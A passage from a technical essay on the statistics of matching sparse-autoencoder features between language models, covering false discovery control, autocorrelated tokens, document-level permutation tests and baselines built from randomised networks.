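Near-copies among SAE features are positively dependent, which is probably harmless. However, some SAE designs allow only a fixed number of features to fire at once, so one feature firing can prevent another from firing. This creates negative dependence, so the positive dependence condition may not hold. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) notes that Benjamini-Hochberg has no guarantee under arbitrary dependence. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (2026) describes it as quite restrictive and says that Benjamini-Hochberg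 appears to work for many important distributions that do not satisfy it.

The Benjamini-Yekutieli method is valid under any dependence but, as *Multiple testing* (2026) points out, less powerful. It divides every threshold by

$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1m ,$$

which is 2.3 for five tests and about 11 for 32,768. In the table above, it declares only one match. For features with strong matches, a factor of 11 in the p-value makes little difference. With 1,000 independent observations, the correlation that a single match must reach rises from about 0.15 to 0.16.

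Controlling the false discovery rate limits the average share of false findings over repetitions of the study, but dependence makes the share in any one repetition less predictable. If 1,000 features are near-copies of one another and have no counterpart, most repetitions will match none of them and a few will match all 1,000. A report of 2,000 matches could then be almost entirely correct or half wrong, even though the false discovery rate is below 5 percent.

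### How many shuffles a long list needs

These methods require very small p-values, which take many shuffles to obtain. With 32,768 features and $q = 0.05$, the lowest Benjamini-Hochberg threshold is $0.05/32{,}768$, or about 0.0000015. If only one feature has a counterpart, reaching that threshold takes about 655,000 shuffles, and each shuffle requires recomputing a billion correlations for two SAEs of this size. Benjamini-Yekutieli would require about 7.2 million shuffles.

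Fewer shuffles are needed when many features have strong matches, because the p-value threshold rises with rank. With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, and Benjamini-Hochberg can declare matches if at least 656 features reach it. Gröger and colleagues used Benjamini-Hochberg for their 204 pairs of models, where 500 shuffles are enough if at least nine pairs reach the minimum p-value. The max-statistic method makes a single comparison for the whole table, so 999 shuffles are enough for any number of features.

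Researchers can also pool the shuffled scores of different features. Shuffling 32,768 features 999 times gives about 33 million chance scores, enough to compute very small p-values. Pooling assumes that the features have the same chance distribution, so researchers should pool only features that fire about equally often.

Alternatively, the researcher can estimate the false discovery rate by counting. Suppose a study of how features are connected draws 20 samples of text, links the pairs of features that are strongly correlated in each sample, and repeats everything with shuffled activations. If 10,000 links appear in at least one sample of the real data and 9,000 do in the shuffled data, about 90 percent of the real ones could be due to chance. Requiring links to appear in at least three samples leaves 2,000 real links and 40 shuffled ones, which lowers the estimated rate to 2 percent. However,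 a single shuffled run gives only a rough count, which can vary a great deal between shuffles when features are dependent. Shuffling each feature separately gives the right average number of links but hides this variation.

Almost every feature may be correlated with something in the other model. In a very large sample, Benjamini-Hochberg could then declare all 32,768 features matched and still control the false discovery rate, even if most of the best matches had correlations below 0.05, so the researcher still has to set a minimum correlation.

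### Dependence without correlation

Because shuffling tests independence, the best match can exceed the best match in every shuffle even when no feature has a true correlation above zero. In the prose and code example, where the variance ratio $\tau^2$ was 2, a 5 percent test of one pair gave a false positive about 12 percent of the time. DiCiccio and Romano (2017), in *Robust Permutation Tests For Correlation And Regression Coefficients*, prove that $\tau^2$ can take any value from zero upwards. They also show that a shuffling test can find a significant positive correlation where the true one is negative.

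Searching for the best match greatly increases the error. Suppose that a feature has 98,304 candidates like the one in that example, each with its own coin tosses in code, and that there are 1,000 observations. The real correlations scatter 1.4 times as widely around zero as the shuffled ones. The best match after shuffling rarely exceeds 0.155, but about 26 of the real correlations do, so the test rejects almost every time. The test is right to reject independence, since all these features are active in a related way, but the rejection is not evidence of a positive correlation.

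The rescaling that DiCiccio and Romano propose keeps the test exact if the features are independent and, in large samples, gives it the right error rate if they are dependent but uncorrelated. In a search, the researcher would divide every correlation in the table by its own estimated $\tau$, both for the original order and for each shuffle, and then take the maximum. But the large-sample result applies to a single pair, and a maximum over thousands of candidates depends on the extreme tails, where the approximation is least reliable. Splitting the documents is a useful check. Only one pair per feature is tested on the second half, so in this example the error rate there would be about 12 percent even without rescaling, and the estimated correlation would be close to zero.

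## Text as a sample: tokens that depend on one another

A feature's activation on one token often predicts its activation on the next, so a text of 30,000 tokens can contain far fewer than 30,000 independent observations. A test that treats every token as independent will find significant correlations between unrelated features. Neuroscientists have studied this error closely because brain signals also change slowly.

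### Nonsense correlations

Between 1866 and 1911, the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England and the death rate both fell. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, calculated a correlation of 0.95 between their 46 yearly figures. By the usual formula, that is 6.45 standard errors from zero, and the odds against it arising by chance are many millions to one. But the formula assumes that one year's figure gives no information about the next, and both series fell steadily for decades. Yule thought the correlation was a fluke that would disappear over a much longer period.

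Yule illustrated the problem with two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero, but over a short stretch each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is close to 1 or −1. In samples shorter than a cycle, the correlations furthest from the true value of zero are the most common. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner (2017), in *Yule's "nonsense correlation" solved!*, proved the effect mathematically for two independent random walks in continuous time. A longer random walk doesn't reduce the effect, because its drift grows with its length.

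In *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, Meijer (2021) demonstrated the error by comparing the recorded firing rates of 40,010 neurons in 58 mice with the prices of Bitcoin and Ethereum at the time of each recording. The prices could not have affected the neurons, so every significant correlation was a false positive.

| Test | Neurons with a significant correlation |
|---|---|
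| Textbook test, Bitcoin | 70.5% |
| Textbook test with Bonferroni correction, Bitcoin | 34.7% |
| Shuffling the prices minute by minute | 41.5% |
| Comparing with prices from other dates | 5.6% |
| Shifting the prices in time | 4.2% |

Only the last two tests, which both preserve the slow movements of the price, came close to the intended 5 percent. The Bonferroni correction did not help because the individual p-values were already wrong. When Meijer filtered the slow trends out of the prices, far fewer neurons correlated with the filtered prices.

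The error can affect serious conclusions too. Several studies had reported that 10 to 40 percent of neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, track how much reward an animal expects from an action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied a standard test to simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random. The test classified 42 percent of them as tracking expected reward, when just under 10 percent should have passed by chance. With a test that avoids the problem, they could not detect such neurons in recordings where earlier studies had found them.

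Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, argues that a correlation between two time series should mean a relationship that holds across repetitions of the experiment, not across moments within one session. Two signals are unrelated if their whole histories are independent of each other, even if each signal varies smoothly over time. In a comparison of language models, a document is the natural counterpart of a session.

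### Features that stay active

Some features respond to a single word, while others follow the topic, language or format of a passage and stay active for a paragraph or more. Chance correlations between these longer-lasting features are much larger than you would expect from their firing counts.

Suppose that a feature fires on 100 tokens of a 30,000-token text, and that 32,768 candidates in the other model also fire on 100 tokens each. If all the firings are scattered independently, the highest correlation that arises by chance is typically below 0.05. If each feature instead fires on 100 consecutive tokens, starting at a random place in the text, about three candidates will start firing within one token of where the feature does. The highest chance correlation is then usually 0.99 or higher. Fisher's exact test would treat this single coincidence as about 100 separate ones.

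A minimum number of firings should therefore refer to separate passages, preferably separate documents. Ten firings in one passage are little better than one.

Position causes a different problem, because a feature may be most active at the beginning of each text and decline from there. Two features with this pattern will correlate in every document, even if they respond to nothing else in common. More text won't remove this correlation, because it isn't due to chance.

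### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the dependent ones. The simplest case is a first-order autoregressive series, in which each value's deviation from the mean is a fixed fraction $a$ of the previous value's deviation, plus independent noise. The autocorrelation of this series, which is the correlation between values $j$ tokens apart, is $a^j$, so $a$ is the lag-one autocorrelation.

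Let the other feature have lag-one autocorrelation $b$. If the features are unrelated, the products of their deviations at two tokens $j$ apart have a correlation of $(ab)^j$. Adding up these correlations gives the variance of the activation correlation in a long text:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) \approx \frac1n\Big(1+2\sum_{j\ge1}(ab)^j\Big) = \frac1n\cdot\frac{1+ab}{1-ab} .$$

Independent observations would give $1/n$, so the effective sample size is

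$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab} .$$

Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace this formula to a 1935 paper by Bartlett. Researchers in other fields also use it. For example, *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall* puts the effective sample size in place of $n$ in the textbook $t$ formula.

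With 30,000 tokens and $a = b = 0.99$, there are only about 300 effective observations. For a correlation of 0.1, this lowers the $t$ value from 17.4, which would be overwhelming evidence against independence, to 1.7. The one-sided p-value is then about 0.04, which is barely significant for a pair chosen in advance and worthless as evidence for a pair found by searching thousands of candidates.

An autocorrelation of 0.99 is plausible for a feature that follows a topic. An on-off feature would have that autocorrelation if it were active for 10 percent of tokens, in runs that started and stopped at random and averaged about 110 tokens. With the same autocorrelations, Gurnee and colleagues' 100 million tokens would amount to about one million effective observations.

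The formula depends on the product $ab$, so both features must be autocorrelated for the sample to shrink:

| Lag-one autocorrelation in A | In B | Effective size of 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 30,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 10,100 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 3,100 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 300 |

The effective sample size depends on which two features are compared, so no single value applies to a whole table of correlations. Dependence between tokens barely reduces it when a topic feature is compared with a feature that responds to scattered commas, but cuts it to a small fraction of the token count when both are topic features.

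Real activations may not follow the first-order pattern. A more general formula, which Afyouni and colleagues also review, divides $n$ by the sum of the products of the two autocorrelations over all distances, forwards and backwards. Autocorrelation estimates at long distances are mostly noise, so researchers usually set them to zero beyond some point, such as a fifth of the series length. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* uses a similar sum and notes that the estimated variance can be negative. When that happens, researchers usually use $1/n$ instead, which is the variance without any correction for dependence.

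Afyouni and colleagues correlated one person's resting brain activity with activity in 114 regions of another person's brain. The uncorrected test found significant correlations in 40 regions. With their correction, three remained, or 2.6 percent of the 114. They also show that the older formulas can fail when the true correlation isn't zero, because those formulas ignore the relationship between the two series. Inserting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into Fisher's formula may therefore not give a valid test of whether a correlation exceeds 0.5.

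### Tokens grouped in documents

Most text samples consist of many separate documents. A simple model assumes that different documents are independent and that any two tokens in the same document are equally correlated, however far apart they are. Let this within-document correlation be $\rho_A$ for the feature in model A and $\rho_B$ for the feature in model B. With $m$ tokens in each document, the variance of the correlation between unrelated features grows by a factor of about

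$$1+(m-1)\,\rho_A\,\rho_B .$$

Suppose a sample has 100 documents of 300 tokens each, and each feature's activations have a correlation of 0.3 between tokens in the same document. The variance of the estimated correlation between two features is then $1+299\times0.09$, or 27.9, times what it would be if the tokens were independent, so the 30,000 tokens are equivalent to about 1,075 independent observations. If the two features are unrelated, a permutation test that shuffles individual tokens would find a significant positive correlation about 38 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

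The first-order formula would miss most of this. The lag-one autocorrelation inside a document is also 0.3, so the formula gives an effective sample size of about 25,000. But the effective sample size depends on how long the correlation lasts, and in this example it lasts for the whole document.

The loss also raises the correlation that a best match can reach by chance. For 32,768 candidates with activations close to normal, the limit given earlier is 0.03 with 30,000 independent observations and 0.14 with 1,075. Lan and colleagues used 30,000 tokens for Pythia and discarded pairs with correlations below 0.1. That cut-off would remove chance matches if the tokens were independent, but it might not if the features were this dependent within documents. Their features are also sparse, which can raise chance correlations further.

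Adding documents increases the effective sample size much more than lengthening them. If each of the 100 documents had 3,000 tokens instead of 300, the effective sample size would rise only from 1,075 to 1,107. Dividing the same 300,000 tokens among 1,000 documents of 300 tokens each would raise it to about 10,750.

Unequal document lengths reduce the effective sample size further. The formula then uses $\sum_d m_d^2/\sum_d m_d$ in place of $m$, where $m_d$ is the length of document $d$. Suppose 99 documents have 100 tokens each and one has 20,100. The total is still 30,000 tokens in 100 documents, but the effective sample size is only about 25, because one document contains most of the tokens.

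### Shuffling whole documents

A permutation test can account for all this dependence without estimating it. The researcher pairs model A's activations on each document with model B's activations on a different, randomly chosen document, matching tokens by position. As in the max-statistic method, the researcher applies each shuffle to all of model B's features together and then repeats any search.

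Permuting whole documents preserves the runs inside each one. Harris calls the equivalent method for recordings session permutation. In his simulations with no true correlation, it gave uniformly distributed p-values, whereas the standard regression test gave a false positive in all 1,000 simulations. The method assumes that documents are exchangeable, which is a much weaker assumption than that tokens are.

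The test has little power with few documents. Five documents have 120 possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. A random order also leaves one document in its original place on average, and the data in that document stays correctly matched and raises the baseline. This is about a fifth of the data with five documents, but only 1 percent with 100. Features that fire in few documents face a similar limit, however many tokens they fire on. If two features fire only in the same one of 100 documents, the p-value can't be much below 0.01, because a random order keeps that document in place one time in 100.

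Meijer avoided the shortage of sessions by drawing 1,000 price series from other dates. A researcher comparing language models can do the same by running model B on fresh sets of documents from the same collection. This takes more computation, but it provides as many unrelated comparisons as necessary and never matches a document with itself.

Documents of different lengths can't be paired token by token, so the researcher can keep the same number of tokens from the beginning of each document or shuffle only among documents of about equal length. If a long document is cut into pieces, shuffling them separately would break the dependence between them, so the researcher should keep the pieces together when shuffling or use only one of them.

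Duplicated text causes a related error. If a news story appears on 20 websites, its 20 copies are one observation. Shuffling pairs them with 20 different documents, so the shuffled scores vary less than chance correlations in the original data, and the test rejects the null hypothesis too often. Removing duplicates beforehand solves this. Chapters of one book or pages of one website are harder to handle because they are similar without being copies. The researcher can move them as a group, but this leaves fewer units to shuffle.

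### Keeping positions aligned

Shuffling whole documents still pairs first token with first token, so the baseline includes the effect of position. Suppose position explains 20 percent of the variance of each of two features, in the same pattern, and the features have nothing else in common. Their correlation is 0.2, and it stays at about 0.2 after document shuffling. An observed correlation of 0.25 would then be 0.05 above the baseline. If the researcher shuffled individual tokens instead, the baseline would be zero and the whole 0.25 would count as similarity.

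In the extreme case, two features fire on the first token of every document and nowhere else. Their correlation is 1 in the real data and in every shuffle, so the p-value is 1. This means that the text provides no evidence of a match beyond position, not that the features differ. Gurnee and colleagues partly avoided this problem by leaving out the marker that begins each text.

The same principle can include other broad effects in the baseline. If the documents come from a code collection and a news collection, shuffling only within each collection preserves the correlation caused by both features being more active on code. Document shuffling does not preserve matches caused by both models processing the same word at the same position, so that similarity still counts toward rejecting the null hypothesis.

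### Shifting one long text

If the sample is a single book, there are no documents to exchange, but the test can use a circular shift instead. This moves model B's activations along by some number of tokens and wraps the end around to the beginning. It preserves runs except where the end meets the beginning. Every feature in model B must move by the same amount.

A circular shift assumes that the series could equally well have started at any point. Harris found far more false positives with circular shifts than with a linear shift, because joining the end of the series to its start creates an artificial jump and makes the shifted data a poorer match. His simulated sessions had only 200 time points and about two large changes in each signal, so one jump had a large effect. A single jump should matter less in a book with thousands of separate runs.

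Very short shifts are also uninformative, because a feature that stays active for 100 tokens is still mostly aligned with its counterpart after a shift of 10. Including these shifts raises the baseline and makes real matches harder to detect. Neighbouring shifts give nearly the same score, so 30,000 possible shifts provide fewer than 30,000 independent comparisons.

A linear shift avoids the join by discarding some of the data. The researcher takes the middle part of one series and compares it with equally long parts of the other, shifted earlier or later. Harris tested a version with 19 shifts in each direction, in which the true alignment had to show a stronger association than all 38 shifted ones. For the two types of signal tested, unrelated series passed in 2.7 and 2.9 percent of simulations, and related series passed in 100 and 89 percent. The guarantee requires one of the series to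 be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't depend on when the recording starts. A feature whose activation declines from the beginning of every document is not stationary.

Shifting doesn't keep positions within documents aligned, so position effects can appear as similarity between features. If all documents have the same length, shifting by a whole number of documents avoids this and is a special case of document shuffling. A separate circular shift within each document tests only whether the features fire at the same places within a document, because the baseline keeps the correlation that comes from both features being active in the same documents.

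### Standard errors by document

Clustered standard errors show how precisely the researcher has measured a correlation, which shuffling does not. They treat each document as a unit. Let $u_k$ and $v_k$ be the two activations on token $k$ after subtracting their means and dividing by their standard deviations. Each token's influence on the correlation is approximately

$$e_k = u_k v_k - \frac r2\left(u_k^2+v_k^2\right) ,$$

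and the clustered standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(r) = \frac1n\sqrt{\sum_d\Big(\sum_{k\in d} e_k\Big)^2} .$$

The inner sum runs over the tokens in document $d$. If influences in the same document tend to have the same sign, their sum is large and so is the standard error. For the 100 documents above, the standard error would be about 0.03, compared with 0.006 if the researcher treated the tokens as independent. The formula allows any pattern of dependence within a document but assumes that documents are independent of one another. It also allows for features that are dependent but uncorrelated, as in the prose and code example, because it measures the variability of the products directly.

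A block bootstrap reaches a similar result by resampling. The researcher randomly draws documents with replacement, as many as the sample contains, and recomputes the correlation. Each document keeps both models' activations together, which preserves the pairing between them as well as the runs. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the correlation varies from sample to sample. For a single long text, the blocks are stretches of consecutive tokens. They must be much longer than the runs because each cut breaks the dependence between the tokens on either side.

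Both methods become unreliable when there are few documents or when a few long ones dominate. Their reliability depends on the number of documents in which the features fire. If a feature fires in three out of 10,000 documents, about 5 percent of bootstrap samples will contain none of the three, and in those samples its correlation will be undefined. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* warns that the bootstrap looks simple but fails in some circumstances, and recommends randomization tests where possible.

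These methods also leave position effects in the estimate. If two features correlate at 0.2 only because both decline with position, a large sample will give a narrow confidence interval around 0.2. To remove this effect, the researcher can subtract each feature's average activation at each position before computing the correlation. None of these steps corrects for searching through many feature pairs, so the researcher still has to choose the pair on documents separate from those used for the test.

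Testing on separate tokens from the same documents would not be enough to prevent false positives. When Harris fitted predictions on some time points and tested them on others chosen at random from the same session, unrelated signals appeared predictive in every simulation. Holding out continuous stretches of time still gave false positives in 54 percent of simulations for one type of signal and 92 percent for the other.

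### A word-by-word shuffle

Comparisons of language models with brains face the same problem. In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL's activations to predict magnetic signals from the brains of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* at one word every half second. They then trained the model further on questions about social situations or physical objects, and tested whether its activations predicted the signals better.

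Zhou and colleagues recognised that the recordings were correlated in time, so they divided the chapter into ten continuous chunks when they fitted the predictions. For their significance test, however, they permuted the brain data across words 10,000 times, and they do not mention blocks in their description of the algorithm. For each permutation, they recomputed the difference between the two models' correlations with the recording.

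How much this matters depends on the autocorrelation of the recording and that of the difference between the two sets of predictions. The researchers report neither. The predictions are likely to change gradually, because the model read each word together with the 19 before it, so neighbouring words had almost the same context. If the lag-one autocorrelations were 0.5 and 0.6, for example, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level would give false positives about 11 percent of the time. The researchers corrected for the number of sensors with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, but that method needs valid p-values.

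The model trained on physical questions predicted almost all sensors better between 50 and 275 milliseconds after a word appeared, and almost all of them worse outside that window. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the improvement is specific to language comprehension. But nearby sensors pick up overlapping signals, so a single accidental correlation could also make predictions better or worse for many of them at once. The chapter has 5,176 words, enough for about 50 blocks of 100 words. Permuting those blocks instead of single words would show how many of the differences remain significant.

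## Untrained networks: similarity that comes from the input text

Shuffling whole documents accounts for runs and positions, but it still tests whether two features are independent, and they almost never are. Both models read the same tokens, and most features depend to some extent on the current token, so even two untrained networks can have significantly correlated activations. To measure how much of a correlation comes from training, a researcher needs a baseline that keeps the effect of the shared text.

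### Two features that share only a word

Suppose that one word makes up 5 percent of a text, about as much as "the" does in English. A feature in model A fires on a random half of the word's occurrences and nowhere else. A feature in model B does the same, but with its own random half. Each feature fires on 2.5 percent of tokens, and both fire on 1.25 percent, so their correlation is

$$r = \frac{0.0125-0.025^2}{0.025\times0.975} \approx 0.49 .$$

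In 30,000 tokens, the word occurs 1,500 times, and features A and B each fire about 750 times. Both fire on about 375 tokens, compared with the 19 expected if they were independent, and the textbook formula gives a $t$ value of about 97. Yet among occurrences of the word, B is equally likely to fire whether or not A does.

The correlation hardly depends on how common the word is. If the word makes up a share $q$ of the text and each feature fires on a random share $h$ of its occurrences, the correlation is

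$$r = \frac{h(1-q)}{1-hq} ,$$

which is close to $h$ for any rare word. The next table shows what happens if the two features do agree to some extent.

| Shared firings out of 750 | Correlation over all tokens | Correlation over the word's occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 375 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 450 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| 600 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 750 | 1 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.59 looks like a good match, but most of it comes from the word itself.

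The same separation works for any two features. If $W$ is the current token, the covariance of the activations $X$ and $Y$ is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y) = E\big[\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y\mid W)\big] + \operatorname{Cov}\big(E[X\mid W],\,E[Y\mid W]\big) .$$

The first term, the within-token part, measures whether the features are more active on the same occurrences of a given token. The second, the between-token part, measures whether they are active on the same tokens on average. The within-token part is zero in the first row of the table.

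### Why untrained networks respond to words

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Before training, these numbers are random, but they are the same every time the token appears. The layers apply fixed operations to them, so an untrained neuron tends to have a similar activation whenever a given token appears. A neuron in another untrained network also has a typical activation for each token. The two neurons' typical activations are unrelated, but they will agree somewhat by chance on the most common tokens, and this agreement recurs whenever those tokens appear in the text.

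More text doesn't remove these correlations. If two neurons respond only to the current word, the number of independent observations is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_w p_w^2} ,$$

where $p_w$ is the share of the text that word $w$ makes up. For 100 equally common words this is 100, whether the text has 30,000 tokens or 100 million. Real word frequencies are very uneven. Under Zipf's law, the second most common word is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. A vocabulary of 50,000 words then gives an effective number of only about 80. With 80 observations, the limit given earlier for the best match among 4,096 unrelated candidates is about 0.46. This is a rough figure, and real untrained neurons also respond to surrounding words, which probably lowers it.

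SAEs can find clearer features than these in an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. For one version, they replaced all the weights with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weight matrices. Another version kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest, and a third used the published weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector as the embedding each time a token appeared.

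A language model scored the SAEs by describing what each of 100 features responds to, then judging from the description whether marked tokens in a passage activate the feature. For Pythia-6.9b, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The control used trained weights but did not give each word a consistent embedding, and it scored near chance, so these scores depended more on consistent embeddings than on training. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer transformers.

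The randomised networks' features were simpler, however. In the examples that Heap and colleagues give, one feature of a randomised Pythia-6.9b responds to "tasks" and another to "small". To measure this, they computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t s_t \log s_t ,$$

where $s_t$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $t$ in the passages that activate it most. The entropy is zero for a feature that responds to one token and rises as its activation spreads over more. In trained models it increased from layer to layer. In randomised models it was usually lower and did not increase. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

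Heap and colleagues did not compare features across networks, but if SAEs on two randomised networks each have a feature for "tasks", those features will have a correlation close to 1. So a high best-match correlation between SAE features is not enough to show that two models learned the same thing.

Heap and colleagues propose one explanation: the text itself is sparse, because any given word or topic is usually absent. Suppose that a token's embedding is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a long list of properties, nearly all zero, and $D$ gives each property a direction. A random layer that multiplies $\mathbf{x}$ by $W$ produces $(WD)\mathbf{z}$. This changes the directions but keeps the same few properties active, so an SAE may still be able to find them. In small simulations, random networks also seemed to increase sparsity. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect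 matters more. They also cite work on chess, where SAEs did much better on trained networks than on random ones, so their result may not extend beyond language.

### A randomised Pythia and a randomised BERT

In response to this finding, Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70m and on a copy with the same embeddings but otherwise random weights, using 100 million tokens for each. They then matched and scored the features as in their main comparisons, over 40,000 tokens. Only about 1 percent of the pairs (roughly 330 of 32,768) passed the filters. The SVCCA and RSA scores were very low, even between corresponding layers. Lan and colleagues conclude that their method detects structure that the model computes, not just the sparsity of the text.

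The low scores support this conclusion, particularly because the two networks had the same embeddings. But SAEs trained on so few tokens also match poorly when both models are trained. When Lan and colleagues compared their SAEs with published ones for the same trained Pythia-70m, fewer than 5 percent of pairs survived, and they found almost no similarity at layers 2 and 4. A low score for the randomised model at those two layers is therefore not evidence about the effect of training.

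The comparison also pairs a trained network with a randomised one. A researcher would compare two randomised networks to measure how much similarity comes from shared text, since both may have features for the same single words. A trained network may have replaced many of those features with broader ones. SVCCA and RSA compare the SAEs' weights, and Lan and colleagues don't report activation correlations for the randomised model. Their result is evidence that randomised networks don't share the geometry of trained ones, but not a baseline for activation correlations.

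*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) compares trained networks with many randomised copies. The title refers to a 2009 study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result using BERT, an early language model from Google, with random weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and correlated each layer's main directions of variation with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, but the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests and don't expect these correlations to survive a correction.

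Their next experiment shows a problem that no such correction can solve. They used 1,000 sentences to train a simple classifier to predict sentiment from each layer of the trained BERT, then did the same for 100 copies with random weights. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. This is probably because a random network carries information about which words a sentence contains, and words such as "terrible" reveal the sentiment. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

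In a third experiment, they predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations on their names. This time the 100 random copies kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in the coordinates, and the activations after the last random layer still explained about 38 percent. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random copies, but much of their advantage over guessing came from information already in the embeddings. These experiments compare a network with human labels, but the same method could compare it with another network's features.

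### Trained pairs against randomised pairs

The corresponding test for two language models repeats the whole comparison on randomised networks. The researcher first matches the trained models' features and computes a score, such as the median best-match correlation. The researcher then randomises both models, trains new SAEs if the features are SAE units, runs the same text through both models, and repeats the matching and scoring. If $b$ of $K$ randomised pairs score at least as high as the trained pair, the p-value is again $(1+b)/(K+1)$. The null hypothesis is that training made no difference to the score.

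This baseline keeps the text, architecture, tokenisation and number of candidates the same. It needs at least 19 randomised pairs to reach a p-value of 0.05, which means 38 networks if no network appears twice. Reusing networks saves computation, but the scores are then not independent.

Researchers can make the baseline stricter by randomising less of the model. Méloux and colleagues suggest several such baselines, including reinitialised blocks and partly trained checkpoints, and point out that each helps answer a different question.

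| Baseline | What it preserves besides the text and architecture | What a higher score for the trained pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Nothing learned | Training increased the similarity |
| Trained embeddings, other weights random | What the embeddings learned | Training the layers increased it |
| One block random | What the rest of the model learned | Training that block increased it |
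| Early checkpoint | What the model learned first | Later training increased it |

If two models have learned similar embeddings, a baseline that keeps those embeddings includes some learned similarity. A baseline that uses early checkpoints includes similarity from whatever the models learn first, which is probably simple statistics such as which words are common. Méloux and colleagues did not test early checkpoints. The earliest checkpoint in Nandan and colleagues' study of GPT-2 neurons, at 100,000 steps, would be far too late to use as a baseline, because universal neurons were already nearly as common then as at later checkpoints.

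Randomised networks can have different activation distributions from trained ones, so their scores may differ for reasons unrelated to what the models learned. Heap and colleagues partly address this by preserving the mean and variance of each weight matrix. On several measures, this made the randomised models more like the trained ones than models with the original starting weights were. The activations can still differ a great deal. Among the example features from layer 12 of Pythia-6.9b, the highest activation is 8 in the trained model and 46 in the randomised version that kept its embeddings. These are only single features, and scale alone doesn't affect a correlation. Firing rates do affect it, however. SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active on each token, like those of Heap and colleagues, have the same average firing rate on any network, but the rates of individual features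 can still vary. A researcher should therefore compare trained and randomised features that fire about equally often.

The result can depend on how the networks are randomised. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, compared an image-recognition network trained on one set of images with 50 networks trained on another. They counted how many of the 50 pairs had a significantly higher CKA than pairs of random networks. In the third of eight blocks of layers, all 50 did when the random networks were made by shuffling the trained weights, but none did when they were made by adding strong noise to those weights.

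Randomised networks can be more alike than trained ones. Cui and colleagues found a first-layer CKA of 0.99 between two networks they had randomised with noise, and 0.95 between a trained network and a further-trained version of it. Both random networks preserved the similarities between pictures almost unchanged, whereas training had altered them. The same could happen with SAE features if randomised networks have many single-word features that match almost perfectly and trained networks have more features that depend on context. The trained networks could then score lower overall even though they share much that they learned. Comparing only features with similar entropy would make this less likely.

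### Removing the similarity of the inputs

Cui and colleagues propose subtracting the input's contribution by regression. For each network, they make a table $K$ of the similarity between every two inputs, as measured by the network's activations. They make another table, $K^0$, from the raw inputs. They then find the number $\alpha$ for which $\alpha K^0$ comes closest to $K$, and keep the remainder:

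$$K_{\text{adj}} = K - \alpha K^0 .$$

Computing CKA from the adjusted tables measures similarity that the raw inputs do not explain. The adjustment lowered the two random networks' score from 0.99 to 0.43 and the trained pair's from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained pair now scored higher. In the fourth block, ordinary CKA identified either none or 28 percent of the 50 trained pairs, depending on the randomisation method, while the adjusted version identified all of them with either method.

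From the fifth block on, neither version identified more than 4 percent. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers may really differ, since the two picture collections contain different kinds of objects. But their correction also assumes that input similarity has a linear, additive effect, an assumption that may not hold after many layers. Subtracting the similarity in the previous layer instead of the raw input improved detection in deep blocks, but it also discarded everything the earlier layers had computed. For text, the adjusted score also depends on how the researcher measures similarity between inputs, for example by the words two passages share.

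For individual features, the simplest equivalent is to subtract each feature's average activation on each token and correlate the remainders. In the one-word example, this subtracts 0.5 from both features on every occurrence of the word. The remainders are 0.5 or −0.5 on those occurrences and zero elsewhere, and their correlation is zero.

However, shuffling these remainders over the whole text does not give a valid test because they are dependent but uncorrelated, like the features in the prose and code example. The variance ratio $\tau^2$ is 20 here, compared with 2 in that example. A test at the 5 percent level would give a false positive about 36 percent of the time. Clustering the standard errors by document avoids this problem.

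### Shuffling among occurrences of the same token

A permutation test can instead keep the tokens aligned by randomly reassigning model B's activations among positions with the same current token. An activation on "bank", for example, can move only to another occurrence of "bank". The rest of the procedure is the same as for document shuffling. The null hypothesis is that the two models' activations are independent given the current token.

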